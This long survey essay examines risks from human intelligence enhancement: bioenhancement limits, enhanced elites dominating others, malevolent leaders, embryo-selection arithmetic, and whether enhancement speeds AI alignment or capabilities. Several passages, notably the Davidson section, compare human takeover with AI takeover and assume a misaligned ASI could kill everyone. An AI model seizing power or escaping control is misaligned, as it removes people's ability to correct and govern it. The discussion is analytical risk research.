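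*Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* describes the hope for lasting, finely tuned changes as an extrapolation from a few drug studies. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, doubts that the drugs' effects count as moral enhancement, since by the same standard alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could make people "more moral" too. Brain stimulation seems similarly limited. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it is likely to alter a person's tendency to make some moral decisions but not others, and is unlikely to produce a universal improvement.

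Perhaps the most effective treatment that Persson and Savulescu mention is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and so the risk that they will offend. It suppresses one desire without making anyone more altruistic. No comparable treatment exists for the wish to kill on a vast scale, which may come from hatred, ideology or despair. A small average increase in trust among volunteers falls far short of the 98% reduction in malicious people that the worked example would require.

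*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that even a treatment that reliably made people more altruistic could reduce the threat from some malicious people but increase it from others. Someone who kills for money might stop if they cared more about their victims. But someone who wants to end humanity to spare animals enormous suffering might become more determined.

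## The view that enhanced people could dominate everyone else

Persson and Savulescu mainly feared what a few malicious people would do with the discoveries of a more intelligent population. Other critics fear that a sufficiently superior minority of enhanced people could come to rule everyone else, and might treat them as badly as humans have treated weaker peoples and other animals.

### The exchange under *How to Make Superbabies*

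The most direct debate about this took place in 2025 under *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on the forum LessWrong about using genetic technology to produce healthier and more intelligent children. A commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis wanted the project to face much more criticism before anyone funded it. Dukakis began with the worry that humans could lose their dominance to something more intelligent, which forum members call the "second species argument" and usually apply to AI. Dukakis thought that, on the face of it, the argument fits enhanced humans better than AI, because humans have a record of denying that animals matter morally on the grounds that they lack human mental abilities, and enhanced people might come to think the same way about everyone else.

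Dukakis did not find ordinary people's decency reassuring. Most people have never held great, unaccountable power, so they may be nice only because they have to be. Enhancement could give some people that kind of power over the rest. To predict how they would use it, Dukakis looked at how humans have treated genetically distinct populations that had far weaker technology, including by conquering, enslaving and exterminating them.

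This history is good evidence that ordinary human values do not reliably protect the weak. It is weaker evidence that enhanced children would dominate everyone else, because the conquerors were usually outsiders already backed by armies and states, while most enhanced children would grow up among unenhanced relatives and under existing laws. The comparison would be much closer if a government raised enhanced children apart from other people, or if they later founded their own state.

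tsvibt replied that about 99% of people are either kind or at least harmless, in that they would not actively hurt others even if they could. He admitted that the number was a rough guess. He also doubted that one enhanced person could do enough damage to compare with ASI. An ambitious and disagreeable person with an IQ of 160 might build a large company, but he saw no reason to think that the same person at 195 could kill everyone while working alone. Harm on that scale would take many people working together, as they do in the companies that develop AI.

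Dukakis answered that enhanced people could find and befriend one another, so they would not be acting alone. The result might look like ordinary human conflict, with intelligence making each side more effective. Another critic thought the wars and genocides of the twentieth century refuted the 99% figure, and expected at least 20% of Americans to support efforts to harm him or the people he cared about. Another commenter guessed that 97% of people are not sociopaths but that only about 60% would avoid teaming up with one. By that guess, 1,000 enhanced people would include 30 sociopaths and about 370 others who might work with them.

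All of these guesses could be roughly right, because they are about different things. Someone who would never hit a neighbour may still vote for a persecuting government or work in its offices, and genocides have depended on many such people. tsvibt's figure therefore addresses the fear of enhanced murderers better than the fear of an enhanced faction. He accepted that conflict between large groups was a serious worry, but he did not see what it had to do with a few unusual families having very clever children. That description fits the first years of the technology, but it would fit less well once enhanced people numbered in the hundreds of thousands and saw themselves as a group.

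Another commenter pointed out that people with IQs above 160 do not regard those below 100 as morally worthless, and that most people think it is wrong to kill or forcibly sterilise people with an IQ of 60. The second point offers limited reassurance, because within the past century Nazi Germany murdered disabled people in large numbers and more than half of US states passed laws that allowed forced sterilisation. Most people now condemn these policies, but many educated people supported them at the time.

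The critics disagreed about how enhancement compares with AI as a threat. The critic who cited the genocides conceded that enhanced children were not a threat comparable to AI, since conflicts between humans do not endanger the whole species. He added that such conflicts would matter much more if people built AI that obeyed them. Dukakis did not concede this, and wanted an experienced forecaster to publish separate estimates of the risk from very intelligent people and very intelligent machines. tsvibt agreed that the danger deserved more analysis but still wanted enhancement as fast as safety allowed, because he thought the benefits were large and the risks mostly manageable.

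### Malevolent people in power

A group can be decent on average and still produce a terrible ruler. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people often rise to power and that future technology could allow them to do lasting damage. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of the "dark traits". Psychologists measure four of these: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness without guilt), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). The traits tend to occur together, and many people have one or another to a slight degree.

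Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had malevolent traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and turned on his own friends. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be over-represented among political, military and business leaders, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians crave power and their traits may help them win it. A malevolent leader would be more willing to take reckless risks and make threats, which could turn a crisis into a war. One who ran an AI project might ignore signs that the system was misaligned. In the worst case, a dictator with obedient AI and a technological means of avoiding death might rule the world forever.

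Genetic enhancement could make malevolent leaders more dangerous. Althaus and Baumann expect extraordinarily intelligent people to hold a disproportionate share of influential positions, so each malevolent person among them would matter more. "Extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would pose risks that outweigh any plausible benefits," they write. Such people would also be harder to detect. Much of what psychologists know about psychopaths comes from studying prisoners, many of whom are impulsive. A callous person with good self-control may never see a therapist or go to prison, and could easily lie on questionnaires that measure dark traits.

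Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement, but if it happens, they want parents and clinics to select against dark traits as well. One option would be to reject embryos whose polygenic scores for these traits are in the top 1%. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Even screening with a fairly good score would miss most of the most malevolent people. If enhancement left dark traits unchanged, 1,000 enhanced people would include about 10 from the most malevolent 1% of the population. Screening with a score that explained 5% of the variation in these traits would probably have excluded none of the 10, and with one that explained 30%, it would have excluded one or two. GeneSmith, who co-wrote the Superbabies post, said researchers still know very little about the genetics of personality and would probably need data from at least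 a few million people.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen long-term risks "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident of the connection. They acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good, and that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than any leader's personality does. They do offer some evidence that character matters, since a few people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, governed comparatively well, but a few examples are not enough to establish how much difference personality makes.

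Their proposed remedy has dangers too. A regime could label independence and rebellion "antisocial" and select against them, which would make its rule more secure. Removing dark traits entirely might also backfire, because too much trust makes people easy to exploit. In a later post in *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus names fanatical ideologies alongside malevolent traits as his greatest worries. A brilliant fanatic might be honest, loyal and generous to friends, and so pass any test for dark traits.

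### Whether human rule could be worse than extinction

Most comparisons rank ASI as the greater danger because it could kill everyone. A few people rank enhanced humans as the greater danger because they think some human rulers would do something worse. LWLW, in *All of LWLW's Comments + Replies*, wrote during the Superbabies discussion that "sadism and wills to power are baked into almost every human mind". A sadistic ruler might keep people alive in order to hurt them, while an indifferent AI might only kill them. Researchers use the term "suffering risk" for the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. LWLW considered extinction better than such a future by an effectively infinite margin.

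To make enhancement acceptable, LWLW wanted every enhanced child to be at least 5 standard deviations above average in empathy and 10 below average in sadism. Hardly anyone is that empathetic, and probably nobody has ever been that free of sadism. LWLW also doubted that parents would choose such children, and thought the rich might compete over whose child would rule the world. One reply was that people do not seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and gain more options, which psychologists have some data on.

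Another commenter asked LWLW how much worse than extinction the worst future would be, compared with how much better than extinction the best one would be. The answer determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that humanity must choose between extinction and a gamble whose only outcomes are the best and worst possible futures:

| How bad the worst future is, relative to how good the best is | The gamble is better than extinction if the chance of the worst future is below |
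|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times | 1 in 11 |
| 100 times | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001 |

If the worst future is infinitely worse than extinction, even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. But unenhanced people could also produce a sadistic world ruler, so LWLW's view, taken literally, would make extinction preferable to ordinary human history. If the difference is large but finite, the argument depends on how likely a sadistic ruler is.

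Tom Davidson compares the two kinds of takeover more carefully in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He considers people who seize power with the help of AI, whether or not they are enhanced. He agrees that training will probably make the average AI system more moral than the average person, but points out that whoever or whatever takes over the world won't be average. If an AI took over, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values might be very strange. A human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed and high in dark traits, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

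*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but it describes itself as a rough note and gives reasons for doubt. Future AI systems may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity, and might then fill the future with something of no value to anyone. A human ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people. In the forum discussion, one commenter recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

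*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a forum post from spring 2026, defends the more common ranking. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", here means what a person would want after becoming wiser, learning all the relevant facts and no longer having to fight to stay in power. The post argues that dictators do many of their worst acts to keep their positions, and that they too have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. It adds that even a ruler who wanted to torture his enemies for ever would probably be satisfied with the enemies he had. His cruelty would outweigh all the good in a vast civilisation only if he also wanted to create enormous numbers of new victims, which is a much stranger desire.

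Commenters raised two serious objections. The first is that reflection might not stop some people from enjoying power over others for its own sake, or some believers from thinking a just world must contain a hell. The second is that a selfish ruler might have no interest in creating a vast civilisation. If he kept only a small court to terrorise, there would be little happiness elsewhere to outweigh the misery. One commenter thought giving Putin control of an advanced AI would be worse in expectation than extinction.

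The fear of a sadistic ruler therefore assumes that the ruler wants suffering for its own sake and will keep wanting it, holds power more or less permanently, and can inflict suffering on a huge scale. It also assumes that the alternative is an AI that kills people without making them suffer. Enhancement makes only some of these conditions more likely. A brilliant sadist without ASI would still grow old and would need soldiers and officials who might rebel. A dictator with an obedient ASI would not need enhancement, so the argument is strongest as a warning about any human who controls ASI. Enhancement adds to that danger mainly if it helps the wrong person gain control.

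### Dividing the species

Many objections to genetic enhancement concern fairness or the relationship between parents and children, but some critics see a threat to the species itself (Kornienko, 2025, *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*). Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) made the best-known case of this kind in *Protecting the Endangered Human*. They feared that inheritable genetic changes could eventually create a new species or subspecies, whose members might see ordinary humans as inferior and feel entitled to enslave or kill them. Ordinary humans might foresee this and attack first. Annas et al. considered genocide so predictable that they compared species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction, and they proposed an international treaty to ban cloning people or starting a pregnancy with deliberately modified genes.

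This argument doesn't require the enhanced people to be malicious. Two groups that can't trust each other may each attack because they fear the other will. The unenhanced would have the most reason to attack early, while they still outnumbered the enhanced, so the first victims might well be enhanced children.

In his 2005 reply, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom questioned whether two separate species would form. He thought it more likely that people would be enhanced in different ways and to many different degrees, overlapping with the unenhanced population. Societies already include people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and their laws protect the weak without requiring everyone to have equal abilities. Bostrom pointed out that the tallest 90% of people don't band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, though in principle they could.

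The height example shows that a group can have the numbers and strength to dominate others without doing so. It is less convincing about groups that people identify with, because tall people do not think of themselves as a nation, whereas race, religion and nationality have all served as grounds for enslavement or massacre. Everyone involved in those atrocities belonged to the same biological species, so preventing a new species from forming would not remove the danger. Whether enhanced people lived, married and went to school among everyone else would probably matter more. Cost could decide this, since a technology that only rich families could afford would add a biological division to an existing social one. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017), in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, warn that genetic modification risks new forms of inequality, discrimination and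 conflict.

### Higher moral status

Most people believe that a human being matters more than a mouse, and many accept experiments on mice that might save human lives. The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears that sufficiently enhanced people, or "post-persons", could matter more than everyone alive today in the same way. Moral status is how much a being's interests count and what protection it is owed. If there is one level for beings that can feel and a higher one for persons, Agar sees no reason to assume that persons are at the top. Nobody can describe a higher level, but that is weak evidence against one, since a mouse cannot understand what makes a person special either. Post-persons might then be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for some great benefit to themselves, so Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create them.

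Conscientious post-persons would be no safer than callous ones in this case, because they would be acting on a correct moral principle. Raising enhanced children to be ethical, or selecting against dark traits, would therefore not help prevent the harm.

In 2009, the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected the idea of a moral status higher than that of persons. On his view, a being has the moral status of a person if it crosses a threshold, such as being able to act for reasons and answer for its actions, and everyone past the threshold has the same status. A brilliant physicist has no stronger right to life than a person of average intelligence, and neither would an even more brilliant one. Agar could reply that these examples all come from within the present human range. But he does not say what ability would create a higher status, so his argument shows at most that one is possible.

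It is also odd to object to post-persons because they would matter more. If their interests did count for more, sparing ordinary people at their expense might be favouritism. Ordinary people would still have strong reasons to avoid creating beings who could justifiably sacrifice them. These would be reasons of self-protection, which are all the comparison with ASI requires.

The risk of catastrophe depends less on whether enhanced people would have a higher moral status than on whether they would believe they did. Slaveholders dominated others without a sound theory of moral status, and Buchanan himself recognised the danger that enhanced people might treat others as inferior. Even supporters of enhancement have worried about this. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, from the pro-enhancement institute IEET, asks whether it would be acceptable for posthumans to remove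 all their fellow-feeling for "mere humans". Anyone who did so would give up the inheritance that tsvibt relies on to keep enhanced people safe. An adult able to alter their own mind could make that change deliberately, even if the technology that made them more intelligent had not changed their values.

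## Whether enhancing people raises or lowers the risk from AI

Enhanced people might matter most for their effect on AI development, even if none of them killed anyone or took power. They could solve the alignment problem before anyone built ASI, or they could help someone build it sooner. tsvibt has written an essay arguing each side. He agrees with the hopeful one, but says in the pessimistic one, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, that some of its arguments give him "some real pause". Both essays assume that ASI would kill everyone unless researchers solved alignment first. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would expect enhancement to change the risk from AI less in either direction.

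### Relative speed

More intelligent researchers would speed up both alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. tsvibt therefore asks which processes enhancement would speed up most, and whether the overall effect would be good. In his 2014 book, Bostrom applied a similar rule to technology in general. Under this rule, "differential technological development", society should slow down the technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. The rule alone doesn't settle what to do about enhancement. An online map of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists cognitive enhancement both as a path to superintelligence and as preparation for controlling it.

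Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers would need another 30 years to solve alignment and another 20 to build ASI. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the speed-ups start at once:

| Alignment research | Capabilities research | Alignment solved in | ASI built in | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | Today's speed | 30 years | 20 years | ASI, by 10 years |
| 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 15 years | 10 years | ASI, by 5 years |
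| 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 15 years | 5 years | ASI, by 10 years |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 7.5 years | 10 years | Alignment, by 2.5 years |

If enhancement divides the time needed for alignment and capabilities research by the same number, whichever would have finished first still finishes first. In this example, alignment finishes first only if its speed-up factor is more than one and a half times that of capabilities research.

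Speeding up AI capabilities research and safety research equally can still do harm if safety also depends on something that enhancement does not speed up. Suppose that ASI is 20 years away at today's pace, and that governments need 15 years to negotiate a ban on it, however clever the researchers are. If enhancement doubled the pace of both kinds of research, ASI would arrive in 10 years, five years before the ban.

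Yudkowsky (2013) similarly argued, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, that slower economic growth would give alignment researchers more time ("FAI" is friendly, or aligned, AI). As *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarises his argument, safety research gains less than unaligned AI does from many people working in parallel, because it depends more on insights that build on one another. Unaligned AI also benefits more from computing power.

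He also supports human enhancement, which is compatible with that view because growth mostly pays for more researchers and computers, whereas strong enhancement could produce researchers more able than anyone now alive. tsvibt likewise thinks that alignment would gain most from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research would also gain from a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. If so, a method that gave millions of people 10 extra IQ points could raise the risk from AI, even if a method that produced a few thousand people at +7 SD would lower it. Wide access to a strong method would probably produce both groups, since parents would want different amounts of enhancement.

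### The reversal test

People often prefer whatever they already have. In one survey of Californian electricity customers, 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service chose to keep theirs. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that the same bias lies behind much of the opposition to enhancement. To check for it, they proposed that anyone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall should ask whether lowering it would have good ones. If the answer is no, that person is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to explain why they think it is true.

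tsvibt applies the test to AI in three steps. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk. He calls this a "three-line proof" but adds that it isn't really a proof.

The first step is doubtful. Bostrom and Ord asked about all the consequences of lower intelligence, including worse medicine and more poverty, and almost everyone agrees those would be bad. tsvibt asks only about the risk from AI. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, the number of people above today's IQ 160 level would fall from about 250,000 to about 2,300, and ASI might take many more decades. Someone who expected ASI to kill everyone could reasonably think this would improve humanity's chances of survival, although it would be terrible in other ways. But alignment research would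 slow too, so the answer again depends on how fast it moves relative to AI development.

The test is also weaker for strong enhancement than for small gains, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose that humanity would be safest with an average IQ of 110. A gain of 5 points would then help, but a gain of 50 would overshoot by 40 and might leave people in more danger than now. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

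tsvibt suggests an answer of his own in his pessimistic essay. Laws, schools and regulators have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. The present level of intelligence could then be the safest one for now simply because institutions have had time to adjust to it.

Bostrom and Ord argued that the disruption of adjusting to enhancement would happen once, while the benefits would be permanent. They supported this with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that people don't believe the disruption of adjusting to higher intelligence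 would outweigh the benefits. The argument is persuasive about schools and tax codes but less persuasive about ASI, because a catastrophe during the period of adjustment would also be permanent.

### Reasons to expect less risk

tsvibt's more direct argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. With AI, the number of attempts also matters. People trying to build a powerful system can fail, learn from the failure and try again. People trying to make ASI safe may get only one attempt, because a mistake could kill everyone. They cannot rely on trial and error, so they have to understand the problem in advance, and this is where exceptional intelligence should help most.

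This shows that alignment researchers need more help, but not that they would finish first. If alignment takes more ideas than ASI, that is also a reason to expect it to take longer. The argument is stronger if present-day researchers can't solve alignment at all. Suppose that only people above +6 SD could solve it. A normal distribution predicts that about 8 such people are alive, and most of them probably work on something else. Without enhancement, alignment might then never be solved, rather than taking 30 years, so enhancement could be worthwhile even if it greatly sped up capabilities research. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists.

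More intelligent people might also decide not to build ASI. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, tsvibt argues, and more intelligent leaders would more easily see the danger in their work. Similarly, someone who understands exponential growth well becomes afraid when a new disease has infected a thousand people rather than a million. If many clearly more able people agreed that ASI was too dangerous, ordinary researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance. But a leader who fully understood the danger might still go ahead for fear that a rival would build ASI first.

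Enhancement could also weaken the case for ASI. Supporters of ASI promise cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy, and millions of human geniuses might provide these with less danger. Companies would probably still want AI, since it is cheaper than a human genius, does not sleep and can run as many copies at once. Enhancement might have more effect on voters and governments, some of whom would otherwise oppose a ban on ASI for the sake of medical progress.

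tsvibt also suspects that some clever children turn to AI because schools stifled them or classmates bullied them. Enhanced children would have more friends of similar ability and might prefer doing science with other people to building a machine that does it. He calls this speculative, and he doesn't know how common such childhoods are among AI researchers.

### Why capabilities research might gain more

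In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt distinguishes "Red" capabilities research, which applies proven methods on an enormous scale using large data centres and a lot of money, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas about how minds could work. Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research brings artificial superintelligence closer in the long run.

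Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more than Red research, because Blue research depends more on very difficult ideas. It is also harder to regulate. Inspectors can find a data centre by its demand for power and chips, but they can't easily find a few people working out a theory on home computers. A ban that stopped Red research might therefore not stop the work that enhanced people would do best.

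Regulation itself would gain less from enhancement. Persuading the public and politicians that ASI is dangerous takes patient explanation and time for people to absorb it, and almost everyone who needs persuading is already too old to benefit from embryo enhancement. The same is true of changes in values, such as caring more about future generations. Small differences in speed could have large effects, because once researchers can evade the rules faster than regulators can update them, the rules may fail suddenly, as rules against tax evasion and film piracy often have.

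Alignment research may also benefit less than capabilities research from additional intelligence. Capabilities researchers can test an idea by checking whether it makes a system work better, and one new training method may improve many systems. tsvibt thinks the most important alignment problems will appear only in ASI, so experiments on today's models reveal little about them. Progress in alignment often means discovering why an approach cannot work. New researchers have to learn all these obstacles before they can contribute, and they may still duplicate one another's work.

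Many alignment researchers would dispute part of this, since they already study deception and other faults in existing models. If those faults resemble the ones ASI would have, alignment researchers have nearly as much to experiment on as capabilities researchers do. tsvibt's point about other abilities is harder to answer. Alignment also requires humility, persistence and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which enhancement aimed at IQ might not increase.

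A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose enhancement makes the part of any research that depends on intelligence five times faster. If that part is 90% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research, capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times faster and alignment research only about 1.7 times faster. In the earlier race, ASI would then arrive in under 6 years and alignment in 18. Even infinite intelligence could only double the speed of alignment research, because half of the work would still take as long as before.

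Under the same formula, alignment can also be solved before ASI arrives. Capabilities research depends heavily on computing power, which enhanced researchers could not increase quickly. If only 50% of capabilities research depended on intelligence and 90% of alignment research did, alignment would take about 8 years and ASI 12. Which comes first therefore depends largely on whether reaching ASI requires mainly larger computers or mainly new ideas.

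Money could also raise the risk, because AI companies pay very well and society rarely rewards work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone. Talented people have kept joining these companies despite years of public warnings, so according to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, there is little reason to expect enhanced children to choose differently. Companies might deliberately recruit them. Companies and governments might also rush AI development before the children grew up, because they expected enhanced rivals or regulators advised by enhanced people.

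tsvibt's general reply is that a society which directs its cleverest people into dangerous work has a deep fault, and that repairing the fault also requires intelligence. This may be right in the long run. But people might need longer to repair society than to build ASI, and in that case additional intelligence would do its harm first.

### Intelligence without wisdom

One commenter on the pessimistic essay said that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. A decade ago, they might not have heard of the problem, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement might create difficult new problems without making people better at choosing which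 ones to work on. Another commenter thought the number was lower, because test makers set the scale in rich, healthy countries, but the objection is just as strong if the number is 5 million.

The reply was that strategic competence, like philosophical insight and deep empathy, is a rare ability that requires both high intelligence and other traits nobody has yet identified. A higher IQ can help people with those traits achieve much more, and people without them can partly compensate by being very clever and working very hard.

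Almost none of these people work on AI risk, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 3,000 people work on it and that 1,000 of them have IQs above 145. That would be 1 in 11,000 of the people at that level and 1 in 4 million of everyone else. Intelligence would then make someone several hundred times more likely to work on the problem, even though almost nobody did. The comparison with capabilities research is more worrying. If 10,000 people above 145 worked on that, a gain of 15 points for everyone would raise both numbers about 17-fold, to 17,000 people on AI risk and 170,000 on capabilities, so capabilities research would still have ten times as many.

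Dai offers his own career as evidence for the objection. He published an early design for a digital currency in 1998, ten years before Bitcoin, and was among the first to argue for pausing AI development. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he says he is intelligent but not world-class, and gives an SAT score equivalent to an IQ of about 135. He thinks he was early on both subjects because he distrusted his own ideas, a habit he learned in cryptography, and because he had no employer to please. If overconfidence and institutional pressure can mislead much more intelligent people for decades, genetic enhancement may not be enough without some way to reduce that overconfidence and pressure. His explanation of his own success is weak evidence, but the faults he describes are common among clever people.

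A commenter on his post replied that IQ can often make up for other abilities. A therapist with an IQ of 155 and moderate empathy might help patients as much as one with an IQ of 130 and exceptional empathy, by thinking of more explanations and testing them faster. The commenter added that if more people were very intelligent, more of them would also have other important traits. If 1 person in 1,000 is wise, and wisdom is independent of IQ, about 250 of today's 250,000 people with IQs above 160 are wise. A 15-point gain for everyone would raise that number to about 10,800.

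It would also raise the number of unwise people above that level from about 250,000 to 10.8 million. Whether the overall change is an improvement depends on what the wise and the unwise can each do alone. A few wise people could solve alignment for everyone, provided that AI companies used their solution, but a single reckless group could build ASI and expose everyone to it. A commenter who works on genetic engineering thought an extra 5 IQ points for the whole population might make the world slightly saner, but worried that if a few children had IQs above 160, three out of four might understand the danger while the fourth joined an AI company because the work was so exciting.

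The obvious remedy would be to increase wisdom too, but nobody has a good test for it, and without one researchers cannot find the genetic variants that affect it. tsvibt replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so greater intelligence should help with them. It probably does, up to a point, but intelligence could still increase people's power faster than their judgement. Teaching may be more promising than genetics, since parents and schools could try to teach enhanced children wisdom without waiting for a genetic test.

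### If AI overtakes researchers first

If ASI arrives within the next two decades, children enhanced as embryos will be too young to solve alignment or to hasten ASI. Enhancement could then affect AI only through people's expectations, by making a ban seem like less of a sacrifice or by making companies hurry. If AI surpasses human researchers but stops short of ASI for a few decades, enhanced people would join a field in which AI already did most of the research. It would then matter mainly whether AI sped up alignment research more than capabilities research. Enhanced people might still help check the AI's work.

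In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, defenders answer that ASI has a substantial chance of taking long enough for genetic enhancement to matter, and that methods for adults, such as brain implants, could in theory work much sooner. They also argue that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if it will probably come too late. If ASI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of reaching year 40 without it is about 13%, and the chance of reaching year 50 is about 8%. If humanity will be safe once someone solves alignment, solving it in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore save the world in about 5% of cases. With a 10% yearly chance of ASI, it would save the world in about 1% of cases.

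The calculation assumes that enhanced people would not make ASI more likely before they solve alignment. Suppose unenhanced people would solve alignment in year 50, and enhanced people, who start work in year 20, would solve it in year 40. If the enhanced people's other research raised the yearly chance of ASI from 5% to more than about 7.4% between years 20 and 40, the world would be safer without them.

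Enhanced children would grow up in time to work on alignment only if today's methods had not already led to ASI, either because governments had banned large training runs or because the methods lacked some essential idea. Small-scale research that inspectors couldn't find would be the greatest threat to a ban, and exceptionally intelligent people would be the most likely to supply a missing idea. The futures in which enhanced people have time to solve alignment are therefore also the ones in which they could do the most to bring ASI closer.

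## How far and how soon people could be enhanced

Fertility companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, but it adds only a few IQ points. The methods that might add 50 points depend on steps that nobody has yet carried out safely in humans. Most of these methods also work only on embryos, so anyone enhanced this way would need another twenty years to grow up. AI systems, by comparison, now improve noticeably within months.

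### Drugs, stimulation and better health

The cheapest ways to raise intelligence mostly prevent damage. Giving iodine to people who lack it raises IQ by about 3 or 4 points, according to the discussion under *SRG 4*, a 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant calculated that falling lead exposure added perhaps 5 points to American teenagers' scores between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Later reductions made little difference because lead levels were already low. Such measures can help millions of children, but they bring no further gains once the damage has been prevented.

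Healthy adults have fewer options. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen told the guide's author that he would not be surprised by a 3-point gain from creatine, a common food supplement. tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses drugs and brain training as far too weak. It is less definite about magnetic stimulation of the brain, but says that at best this would probably help people reach their existing peak more often. These are informed opinions, not trial results, though they are consistent with the modest gains on single test tasks that researchers had reported by the late 2000s. Strong enhancement would require at least ten times the 3 points Branwen mentioned.

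### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In fertility treatment, doctors usually fertilise several eggs and transfer one embryo to the womb. Embryo selection means choosing that embryo by its polygenic scores. The gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ and how many embryos there are to choose from. For a score that explains 12% of the differences in IQ between people, the calculation has four steps:

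1. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35.
2. Across the whole population, the predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of 0.35 × 15, or about 5.2 points.
3. Siblings share much of their parents' DNA, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is only about half as large among them. Dividing 5.2 by the square root of 2 gives a spread of about 3.7 points.
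4. The highest of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10 embryos should therefore gain about 1.54 × 3.7, or 5.7 points, over an average embryo from the same parents.

The same method gives the gain for better and worse scores:

| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Spread among siblings | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
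|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 3.7 points | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 19% | 4.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 6.1 points | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos less than doubles the gain. Better scores also bring diminishing returns, because the gain grows with the square root of the share of differences in intelligence that a score explains. In 2014 the studies cited in *SRG 4* could predict only 1 or 2% of those differences. Raising the share from 2% to 19%, a more than ninefold increase, only about triples the gain.

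Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing 1 embryo in 10. That matches the table's last row, so they in effect assumed a genetic score that explains half of all differences in IQ. No company yet claims to have one. Even so, they expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over 50 years. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that choosing the best of 10 could add at most about 9 points, using scores built from common single-letter differences in DNA.

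If 100,000 average couples each had a child whose IQ was raised by 5.7 points, about 15 of the children would score above 160, instead of about 3. But this would add little to the 250,000 people worldwide who would already score that high, and none of the 15 would be likely to surpass the ablest people alive.

### Why real gains are smaller

A score may predict IQ better among strangers than among siblings. For example, if a genetic variant is common in prosperous families, whose children do well at school for other reasons, it can raise a child's score even if it has no effect on intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies contained this kind of error and that researchers can check for it by comparing siblings, who grow up in the same family. This matters for embryo selection because parents are choosing between potential siblings.

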